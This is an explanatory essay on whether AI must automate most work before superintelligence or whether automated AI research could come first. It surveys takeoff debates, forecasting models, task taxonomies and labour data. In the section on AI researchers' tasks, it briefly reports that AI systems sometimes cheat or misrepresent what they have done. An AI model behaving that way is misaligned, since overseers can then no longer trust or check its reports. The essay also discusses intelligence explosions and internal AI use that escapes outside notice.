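# From AGI to superintelligence: must AI automate most work first, or can automated AI research come first?

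## The question and its background

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best people, and groups of people, in almost every intellectual field. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people can. Since at least 1959, researchers have asked how machines might go from human level to far above it. They disagree partly about whether AI has to take over most of the world's jobs before superintelligence becomes possible, or whether AI that does AI research could build superintelligence first, while people still do most other work.

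Three sequences are possible:

1. Broad automation comes first. AI takes over most of the paid work in the economy, physical work included, and superintelligence grows out of the skills, data, money and chips that such an economy supplies.
2. AI research automation comes first. AI does the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI, the automated researchers produce superintelligence, and most nurses, electricians and accountants still have their jobs on the day it arrives.
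3. Both advance together, unevenly. AI might handle nearly all the programming at AI companies, half the work in call centres and almost none on building sites. Customers' money pays for the chips on which automated research runs, and neither process is complete when superintelligence appears.

The uneven sequence has many versions, and many people who sound opposed could each hold one of them. They differ on how far the automation of AI research gets ahead of the automation of other work, and on how much AI research still depends on people outside the field.

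### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People arguing about these sequences tend to mix up three claims: that AI will become able to do one kind of work before another, that AI will actually take over that work earlier, and that one of these events has to happen before the other can.

Work is automatable when AI could do it as well and as cheaply as people, and automated when AI does it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to research, which it defines as automatable once AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, because new tools spread slowly or because regulation requires it. The length of the delay varies by trade. A court might keep paying human interpreters for years after software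 could do the job, whereas an AI company can use a better model on its own code almost as soon as it has one.

The claim about necessity is much stronger than either of the others. If AI took over most jobs before superintelligence arrived, that would settle the historical order but not whether the takeover was needed. Conversely, someone who thinks superintelligence requires experience from hospitals, factories and law firms can accept that AI will soon write all the code at AI companies, and predict that the research will then stall. Benchmark scores help show what AI can automate, and payroll data help show what it has automated. Judging the necessity claim requires evidence about what AI research runs out of when it has to rely on itself.

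The question involves two feedback loops. In the research feedback loop, better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. In the economic feedback loop, better AI brings in more money, which pays for the chips and data that produce better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of both loops, the economic loop can relieve shortages that would otherwise hold back the research loop.

If the research loop is strong enough, the result could be an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The looser meaning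 is more useful here, because a tenfold speed-up that lasted two years would greatly change the order of events even though capabilities would stay finite.

A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, without more or better chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because better software can feed back into research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires manufacturing and construction that take years. This version also depends least on the wider economy, so if it is possible, it seriously weakens the claim that broad automation must come first.

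Cunningham and colleagues, however, distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. An AI might become much better at making AI training cheaper but hardly better at diagnosing patients or running a port. Rapid automated research would then produce a superhuman specialist, which falls short of superintelligence.

### How AI improves, and how researchers track it

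Developers train a model by having a computer repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers so that the model's outputs fit the training data better or score higher on practice tasks. The model's ability depends on the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the data, and the algorithms, which are the methods used to turn calculation and data into a capable model. Researchers find better algorithms mostly through experiments, which also need computing power. This experiment compute comes from the same chips used to train finished models and to run AI systems as researchers, so the three uses compete.

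Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in training methods by how much computation it takes to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They estimate that this amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. If a developer in 2026 uses ten times as much raw computation to train a model as a developer did in 2019, effective compute has grown 10 × 700 = 7,000 times, with the ten coming from chips and the 700 from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the 700 concerns one simple measure of prediction, that a fuller account would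 look at what models can do with their training, and that the gain from a new method can depend on the scale at which developers use it.

This split is one reason the order of events is an open question. AI that takes over researchers' work directly affects the 700. Changing the ten requires someone to buy or build more chips, which depends on factories, power stations and paying customers outside the laboratory.

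Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Cunningham and colleagues name two common measures of the resulting capabilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, and warn that both have flaws.

The research group Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, because a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near the maximum on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks to estimate both how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no test in common, but Epoch AI can put them on one scale because other models have taken the tests of both. The scale's units are arbitrary, so a single score is not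 very informative. The useful measures are the distance between two models and the number of points that the best models gain in a year. Anthropic computes an internal version, the AECI.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". Its staff collect tasks, largely in software and related technical work, and establish how long each takes a skilled person. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The four hours refer to the person's working time; the model may finish in ten minutes, or may be unable to work usefully for four hours on anything. A half-day horizon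 does not mean that AI can replace an employee for half of each day, because a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and most jobs do not consist of neatly specified tasks. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023 and now complete tasks that take experts hours to days.

Both measures over-represent work that a computer can mark, so they track progress in coding and mathematics better than progress in nursing or plumbing. A steep rise in either measure is therefore weak evidence that broad automation is close.

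### What earlier thinkers expected

The idea that AI research might be automated before most other work is older than the field's first real successes. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and, last in his list, people would no longer need to work.

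Good filled in the steps three years later in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and then, at slightly greater cost, of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how its parts fit together, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, meaning faster than it ever had. In his account, unemployment comes only after this, as one of the problems the machines would create, and is caused by cheap robots they had designed. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machines might stop short of genius but still be very useful, transforming research and trading methods, though he thought the odds were against it.

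The famous version of the argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make." People still start from this passage, as Salvaggio (2026) does in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical article about present-day claims that opens with the quotation.

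Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better machines need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of some input. Good also defines his machine as one that surpasses everyone at *every* intellectual activity, so it has already passed AGI before the loop of improvement begins. He never considered a machine that was superb at designing AI but mediocre at law. He did assume that the machine could start on its successor without first being put to work across the economy.

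Eliezer Yudkowsky, then of the Singularity Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky compared an investor who puts the same sum into bonds every year with one who reinvests the returns and so gets compound growth. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he argued that human brains have been the constant investment behind technology so far, whereas an AI that rewrites its own thinking would be reinvesting its returns. He expected such a process either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid rise, because a steady climb at a pace comfortable for humans would require an unlikely balance of forces.

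Hanson (2008), in *What Core Argument?*, was not persuaded. He wrote that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, yet total growth still tends to be exponential. Anyone can pick two factors that reinforce each other, leave out diminishing returns, and get a curve that goes to infinity. By Hanson's estimate, Yudkowsky's argument required a single AI to double its capability about sixty times in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by a smaller jump, and that even a two-year rise would be fast enough for his argument to hold.

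When Hanson and Yudkowsky met again for a live debate in 2011, Hanson granted that growth might become very fast on a world scale, but said the issue was how *local* it would be. He expected useful discoveries to be small and numerous, and to spread between firms as staff changed jobs and talked, so that no team got far ahead on everything at once. He wrote afterwards that innovations also come from a wide variety of users and builders, and the more users the better. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he had written that a well-designed mind would need little enough data for a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, to supply it. On this view, AI does not have to be used across the economy before it can become superintelligent. Hanson's view leans towards AI that improves as the whole economy uses it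 and adds to it.

Their one shared test case was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify itself and improved for a while before it stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and Hanson agreed that self-improvement needs a large stock of knowledge to work on. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had then spent many years feeding knowledge into a successor, Cyc, which had not achieved sustained self-improvement either. Neither program much resembles a modern language model, so the case is weak evidence now.

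Later events have partly supported both debaters. AI progress has relied heavily on internet text and expert demonstrations, as Chan and colleagues note. These carry the kind of knowledge from the wider world that Hanson stressed. But a few companies, with thousands of researchers between them, do the leading work. Several rival companies, leaking ideas to one another, could automate AI research while the rest of the economy lags behind. This possibility now looks quite natural, but neither debater dwelt on it. The process would be spread out by Hanson's standard, even though AI research would be automated first.

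In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that would make part of the dispute measurable. In this literature, a "takeoff" is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI with overwhelming influence. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research project, searched history for cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A takeoff that was not slow by Christiano's definition would therefore be the first such case in about five thousand years.

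A takeoff that the test counts as slow can still be quick. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for people and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as all people do. Over that year, AI output rises from one unit to three while human output stays at one, so the total rises from two to four. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from nearly nothing to one unit, which together with ordinary growth doubled the total. The test therefore counts this takeoff as slow, although AI output grows from about a hundredth of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the test counts the takeoff as fast. The one-year doubling then begins when AI produces only an eighth of what people do, and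 over the previous four years the economy has grown only by that eighth and a little ordinary growth.

If the world passes the test, weaker AI has already changed the economy before the strongest AI arrives. That fits broad automation first, or the uneven sequence, better than a breakthrough inside one laboratory. But world output reflects what people have done with AI more than what AI could do. Superintelligence could arrive while output was still growing at an ordinary rate, if companies used their best systems mainly for research and everyone else was slow to adopt the rest. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's own objection, that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, without looking smooth to those who live through it.

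Tom Davidson tried to combine all these pieces in one calculation in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. To estimate this, he divided a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. The speed is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on training.

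In his best-guess scenario, the transition took about twelve years with human effort alone. It took about five years when AI did a growing share of the research on software and chips and also raised economic output, which paid for larger training runs. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

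Both feedback loops are at work in Davidson's model, so it belongs with the uneven sequence, though research has the lead. He assumed that research tasks would be somewhat easier to automate than others: by the time AI could handle 20% of the tasks in the economy, it might already handle 40% of those in AI research. Physical equipment holds the economy back further. Unlimited AGI without any extra machinery, he guessed, would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up research on chips about a hundredfold. (He called these guesses wild.)

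His milestones concern which tasks AI could "readily" automate, meaning that switching to AI would be profitable and that an organisation could complete the switch within a year if it made this a priority. The model leaves out the delays that occur when organisations have other priorities. He also guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, so AI could become *able* to do every office job, and superintelligence could arrive, before most offices had started using AI for those jobs. The model's median date for AGI, 2043, looks late by the standards of 2026. Its structure has held up better, and later work on whether automated research could speed itself up builds on it.

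### Why the order matters

If broad automation comes first, the public will see it in layoffs, wages and output statistics, probably for years, and governments will have had to respond to weaker systems before they face stronger ones. The automation of AI research is much less visible. Chan and colleagues observe that AI companies use the relevant systems internally first, so machines could take over a large part of AI research without outsiders noticing. They also observe that existing reporting rules either cover such use poorly or don't specify which figures a company must report.

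The other drawback is that people would have less time to adapt, which would matter more in some fields than in others. In computer security, AI might speed up both attack and defence. In medicine, Chan and colleagues explain, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to make a vaccine, ship it and inject it one patient at a time. Slow physical processes could also give people more time to adapt, because new technologies depend on experiments, supply chains and permits, however capable their designer is.

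Whether people expect AI to automate most work first or AI research first also affects what they should work on now. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* frames the contrast as fast versus slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI that takes off controls the process, and the outcome depends mostly on whether that group got the technical details right beforehand. The slower the takeoff, the more useful it is to build the capacity to steer governments and companies through a long series of new technologies.

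## Which work AI can take over first

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers there, argued that AI will take over a large part of ordinary work before it can fully take over research. They were replying to the heads of three AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all described faster research and development (R&D) as one of the main things AI would bring. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to displace large numbers of people in ordinary jobs, in ways that everyone notices, before it dramatically speeds up science and technology.

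Their argument about order has four steps:

1. A researcher's job contains much more than reasoning. Researchers operate equipment, use complicated software, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course.
2. AI that replaces a researcher completely therefore needs agency (the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision), multimodality (the ability to handle images and screens as well as text) and coherence over long stretches of work.
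3. AI with all of these abilities could also do most other jobs, many of which are more routine.
4. So by the time AI can take over research entirely, it will already have taken over a large share of the general workforce's jobs.

To support the first step, Erdil and Barnett looked at the fourteen tasks listed for medical scientists in O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 occupations. They judged that reasoning alone, in which they include writing, coding and mathematics, would be enough for six of them. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug dosages, was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of twelve research occupations by whether they required reasoning alone, skilled use of a computer, or a person in the room.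 Much of the work fell into the last two groups.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model brilliant at mathematics must be close to replacing a scientist. The argument applies less clearly to AI research, which is the kind of research that matters most here.

Erdil and Barnett also have a business interest in the subject. In April 2025 they and Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI can practise ordinary jobs, and whose stated goal is to automate all work. Mechanize benefits if AI developers believe that the profit lies in automating ordinary jobs. Several of Chan's co-authors have an interest on the other side, because they work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

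### Economic value and order

Most of the essay concerns economic value rather than timing. Erdil and Barnett conclude that research has contributed less to growth so far than people tend to assume. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment and buildings to work with. About 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth left over after accounting for increases in labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points to research financed by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, following a 2023 estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, which brings the total to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Better management, learning on the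 job and the spread of know-how between firms explain much of the rest.

Erdil and Barnett then compare how much output responds to labour and to research. In the US economy, 1% more labour of all kinds raises output by about 0.6%, and they estimate that 1% more research raises it by about a fifth as much, or 0.12%. Nobody knows whether those ratios would hold over very large changes. If they did, ten times as much labour would roughly quadruple output (10^0.6 ≈ 4), while ten times as much research would raise it by about a third (10^0.12 ≈ 1.3). Erdil and Barnett also try an assumption much more favourable to research, that it accounts for all growth in total factor productivity. In that case, 1% more research raises output by 0.3%, still only half the effect of labour.

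These comparisons apply when AI workers are plentiful. When they are scarce, the same figures favour research. Erdil and Barnett note that the US spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Suppose AI companies can run only enough AI workers to add 5% to the total workforce. Spread across the economy, they would raise output by about 3%. Assigned to research, they would double the research workforce, which on Erdil and Barnett's own ratio would eventually raise output by 8% or 9%. The true figure would be lower, because the ratio covers laboratories and equipment as well as people. Most of the benefit would also go to firms other than the one that paid for the research, as Erdil and Barnett stress, and this weakens the incentive to use AI for research. It applies less to an AI company whose discoveries go straight into its own next model.

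Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value will come from automating work outside research, AI research could still be automated first. For example, an AI company could automate its own research and, five years later, earn nearly all its revenue from automated accountancy and customer service.

Erdil and Barnett need three more claims to get from where AI will create the most value to which work it will take over first: that AI able to replace a researcher could also do most other jobs, that employers would hand those jobs over fairly soon after AI could do them, and that AI doing only part of the research could not reach superintelligence in the meantime. They argue directly for the first claim. On the third, they give reasons to doubt that automated AI research could keep accelerating by itself, chiefly that experiments need chips. They give the least support for the second,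 about employers, although their picture of visible "waves of automation" depends on it.

### How AI research differs from other research

AI researchers spend their days writing code, launching experiments, reading results and arguing about what to try next. Their work doesn't involve handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples, though somebody has to install and repair the chips. Erdil and Barnett's evidence about physical work therefore has little bearing on AI research, but it is relevant to medicine, chemistry and the design of new chips.

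Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work. AI research is digital and has many clear measures of success, such as whether a change to the training method reaches the same score with less compute. The first company to automate its research would gain a major advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have more expertise in their own work, and better data on it, than they do for other kinds of work. To automate insurance claims, for example, they would have to learn how claims handlers think, but they already employ AI researchers.

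Other features of AI research also favour early automation. Law and medicine reserve many tasks for licensed people, while almost anyone may train a neural network. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so a model that is expensive to run could pay for itself in a laboratory long before it could in a call centre. Research also tolerates failure unusually well. A payroll system that is wrong nine times out of ten is worthless, but a research system that produces nine bad ideas for every excellent one is valuable if experiments can tell them apart.

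Chan and colleagues' reasons are strongest for engineering and small experiments, and weaker for decisions about what to do at full scale. It is easy to check whether code runs, but much harder to check whether a line of research is worth pursuing for the next six months. A large training run also ties up an enormous number of chips, so a company can't run many of them as trials.

The claim that an AI able to replace a researcher could also replace most other workers is wrong about physical work. An AI that could do everything an AI researcher does at a desk still couldn't lift a patient or rewire a house. The claim is much more convincing for desk work, because a system that can plan a long project, learn unfamiliar software and cooperate with colleagues has most of what an accountant or a project manager needs. It seems likely that a great deal of desk work would become automatable at around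 the same time as AI research. Erdil and Barnett make the stronger claim that the more routine jobs would be automated first.

Their stronger version assumes that work people find routine is also easier for AI, and this is often false. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), one of the group's researchers gave AI agents three tasks from the researcher's own job in February 2026:

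- The agents had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing.
- They had to write an article from supplied survey data. Claude Opus 4.5 produced something readable. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, it still contained so many small errors that the researcher would have preferred to start again.
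- They had to move a finished article from Google Docs to the group's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This is about two hours of tedious work for a person, and the agents did worst at it. One struggled even to copy and paste the text. Another copied the main text successfully but made up the footnotes.

The models of December 2026 are much stronger, so those failures are poor evidence of what AI can't do now. It is more interesting that the dullest task went worst, while the one most like AI research went comparatively well.

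Epoch AI cites a METR measurement in which time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer visually than for METR's main set of mostly software tasks. A model with a time horizon of five hours on software could have one of about three minutes on visual computer use. Both horizons were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. Closing the gap takes between five and seven doublings, so on those trends AI would reach a given time horizon on this kind of office work about three years later than on programming. This is a rough estimate, and the lag could be shorter because many clerical tasks are short and AI can sometimes connect to a program directly instead of using the screen. The gap shows how AI could become good at research engineering while it was still bad at a junior administrator's job.

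Erdil and Barnett's reasoning about incentives also implies a commercial reason to automate programming early. They advise AI companies that automating ordinary office work will be more profitable than building models that think like Nobel laureates, and software engineering is ordinary office work that pays unusually well. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, according to Epoch AI, against around 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives roughly $225 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. A company that cared only about selling AI to other businesses would still automate programming early, and doing so would partly automate its own research.

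### Full and partial automation

Erdil and Barnett's argument about skills concerns AI that replaces researchers completely, but research could speed up well before that. Suppose AI can do almost instantly the tasks that used to fill 80% of a researcher's week. The researcher can then spend the whole week on the remaining 20% and finish up to five times as many projects, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows the work. The laboratory might then produce better models much faster, even though AI has not fully automated anyone's job.

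Erdil and Barnett answer that specialised software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding assistants had already automated large parts of research by early 2025, and no explosion of progress had followed. They infer that research tasks depend on one another, so speeding up some of them mostly leaves work waiting on the others. This inference is reasonable for past tools but weaker for AI that keeps taking on more of the remaining tasks. Their essay also appeared before AI wrote most of the code at AI companies.

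Partial automation also has large effects outside research. A call centre in which AI handles 80% of calls needs far fewer people, even if AI can't replace any one of them entirely. So the distinction between full and partial automation doesn't by itself make it more likely that AI research will be automated before most other work, or after it. But it does mean that knowing which of an AI researcher's tasks are left, and how badly they slow down everything else, is more useful than knowing when AI will be able to do the last one.

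### The tasks of an AI researcher

In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho tried to list the tasks that make up AI R&D. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this. The closest occupation it lists, computer and information research scientists, has fifteen tasks, and the first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, describes nearly everything a programmer does.

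Their own list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry, gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The Run category, for example, contains three groups of tasks. Staff watch training runs and catch problems as they emerge, keep large clusters of chips healthy and busy, and make sure that models already in public use stay fast and available. Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts AI might take over at very different times. Each task gets a rating for how far current AI automates it:

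| Rating | What AI contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | A real speed-up or improvement on parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Large pieces of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
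| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Denain, Kwon and Ho call their own ratings quite subjective, but the scale helps separate claims that people often run together. "AI does most of our research engineering" could describe a laboratory with ratings of three, where staff direct every step, or one with ratings of four, where they mostly read and approve. Erdil and Barnett's argument is about a laboratory with ratings of five.

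An average of the ratings could mislead, as Epoch AI partly acknowledges. Some tasks may disappear. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, but AI systems might share results in some other way. New tasks could also appear, or AI might make progress by a route that looks nothing like human research. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before research accelerated sharply. Even if AI reached level 5 on fifty tasks, research might speed up little if the other ten were bottlenecks.

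The tasks that seem hardest to automate involve choosing what to do, coordinating work and knowing whether a result is right. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and mentioned AI's difficulties with reasoning, novelty and reliability. AI has become much better at all three in the two years since. Epoch AI still singles out decisions that require "taste", such as whether to use a promising training recipe at a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well. It also contrasts the tasks used to measure METR's time horizon with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion of success.

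More recent evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, so taste may not be the lasting obstacle that people expected. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent what they have done. A system that cheats or misrepresents its work can't move from 4 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale, however good its ideas are, because somebody has to check what it does.

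This partly supports Erdil and Barnett. Like AI researchers, managers, auditors and engineers need judgement, coordination and honesty about their own results. If those are the last research skills AI learns, the system that replaces AI researchers will probably be able to replace many other professionals too. But by then, AI may already have been speeding up AI research for years.

### How far AI has taken over other work

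An occupation can be within AI's abilities and still be hard to automate. *A Multi-Dimensional Task Taxonomy* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga) rates tasks on three separate scales: cognitive complexity, the physical difficulty of deploying AI, and how far regulation restricts its use. Several AI models rated all of O\*NET, which has 23,850 entries in 923 occupations. AI research is cognitively complex but presents few physical or regulatory obstacles. Much of nursing might be less complex but present more of these obstacles. A forecast based only on cognitive complexity would wrongly predict that AI takes over that nursing work before AI research.

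*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 25.0% of US workplaces now use AI, up 0.4 points since the previous reading. But the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The survey counts a workplace as a user if it uses AI in any business function, so a dental office that drafts appointment reminders with a chatbot counts as much as a software company that has AI do most of its programming.

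Surveys of employees also suggest that AI use is wide but shallow. Gallup found in 2026 that 52% of US workers used AI in their role, 30% at least a few times a week and 15% daily. About half of those users used it for writing and editing, and about half for searching or research. Only 16% mentioned coding assistance, and the same share mentioned automation. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing than before, while most saw no change in how much they collaborated or in the mental effort of their work. Polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* found that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task, which sounds like a 2 on the scale Epoch AI applies to AI research.

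Companies have so far found it hard to turn such help into profit. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. The latter share was about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations using AI at scale had risen from 38% to 44%. Both answers are respondents' own impressions, and managers may find it easier to notice that a report took half the time than to trace the saving in the accounts. Similarly, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found no link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two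 specific uses.

Tinkoff and colleagues also asked where companies were using AI agents at scale. In software engineering, 31% of respondents from technology companies said they were, compared with 10% of all respondents. Software engineering is the trade closest to AI research, and technology companies are the most like AI companies, so this gap is what one would expect if familiarity with the work made it easier to automate.

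Job losses are harder to count. Goldman's economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg explains that this leaves out hiring freezes, posts that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman used a model to estimate in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Over roughly the same period, employment in construction trades connected with data centres rose 319,000 above its normal trend, so AI's clearest effect on hiring so far has been to increase it in work that AI can't do.

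The reasons companies give for layoffs are not very reliable either. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable in between. The timing of layoffs may depend more on the business cycle than on the technology. In October, Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that Goldman's Joseph Briggs had found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, much work could become automatable during a boom with little effect on employment figures, then be automated very suddenly when a downturn comes.

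Expectations of job cuts also call for caution. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount in the coming year, up from 32% the year before. But about twice as many people predicted reductions in the 2025 survey as reported them in 2026.

On these figures, broad automation has barely started. AI assists with much office work but has replaced fairly few people, and it has not changed most physical work. Automation is much further along at AI companies, where AI already writes most of the code. AI has therefore taken over more of AI research than of most other occupations, though neither is fully automated.

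### Why the rest of the economy is slower

Tests of what AI can do look very different from these figures. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on it, but Epoch AI observed at the time that AI's economic effects remained muted. Either the benchmark makes jobs look easier than they are, or employers are slow to use the AI already available.

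Epoch AI mostly blames the benchmark, since real jobs are messier than test tasks. Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Epoch AI uses its own podcast as an example. If AI learns to prepare better questions for a guest than the staff can, the difficult part of the job becomes asking good follow-up questions. Forecasters who treat a job as a fixed list of tasks will therefore tend to predict its end too early.

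*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow adoption. It distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change their procedures, training and lines of responsibility. The essay's historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity.

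Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many real-world skills can be learned only in the real world. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, can't train a better driver in a data centre alone. It has to put a small number of cars on the road, fix what goes wrong and then expand, and it can't hurry because mistakes can kill people. In such fields, slow adoption also limits how capable AI becomes, because AI learns from being used. If most valuable work is like this, even excellent AI researchers in a laboratory would have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

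AI agents may be easier to adopt than electric motors, because they can use the software, documents and messaging systems that an office already has, and a business can try one without rebuilding anything. McKinsey's survey partly supports this, since 32% of respondents said that their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. But in most of these cases, software replaced other software. Flat profits and few layoffs suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far about other departments.

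A better reply is to accept nearly everything they say about hospitals, banks and factories, but point out that an AI company can use its own new models almost at once. AI can also gain experience much more easily there, because it can practise AI research largely inside the data centre. As Chan and colleagues explain, AI agents can quickly test a change to an AI system, observe the result and learn which changes speed up their own progress, whereas in biology they may have to rely on slow, noisy or expensive feedback.

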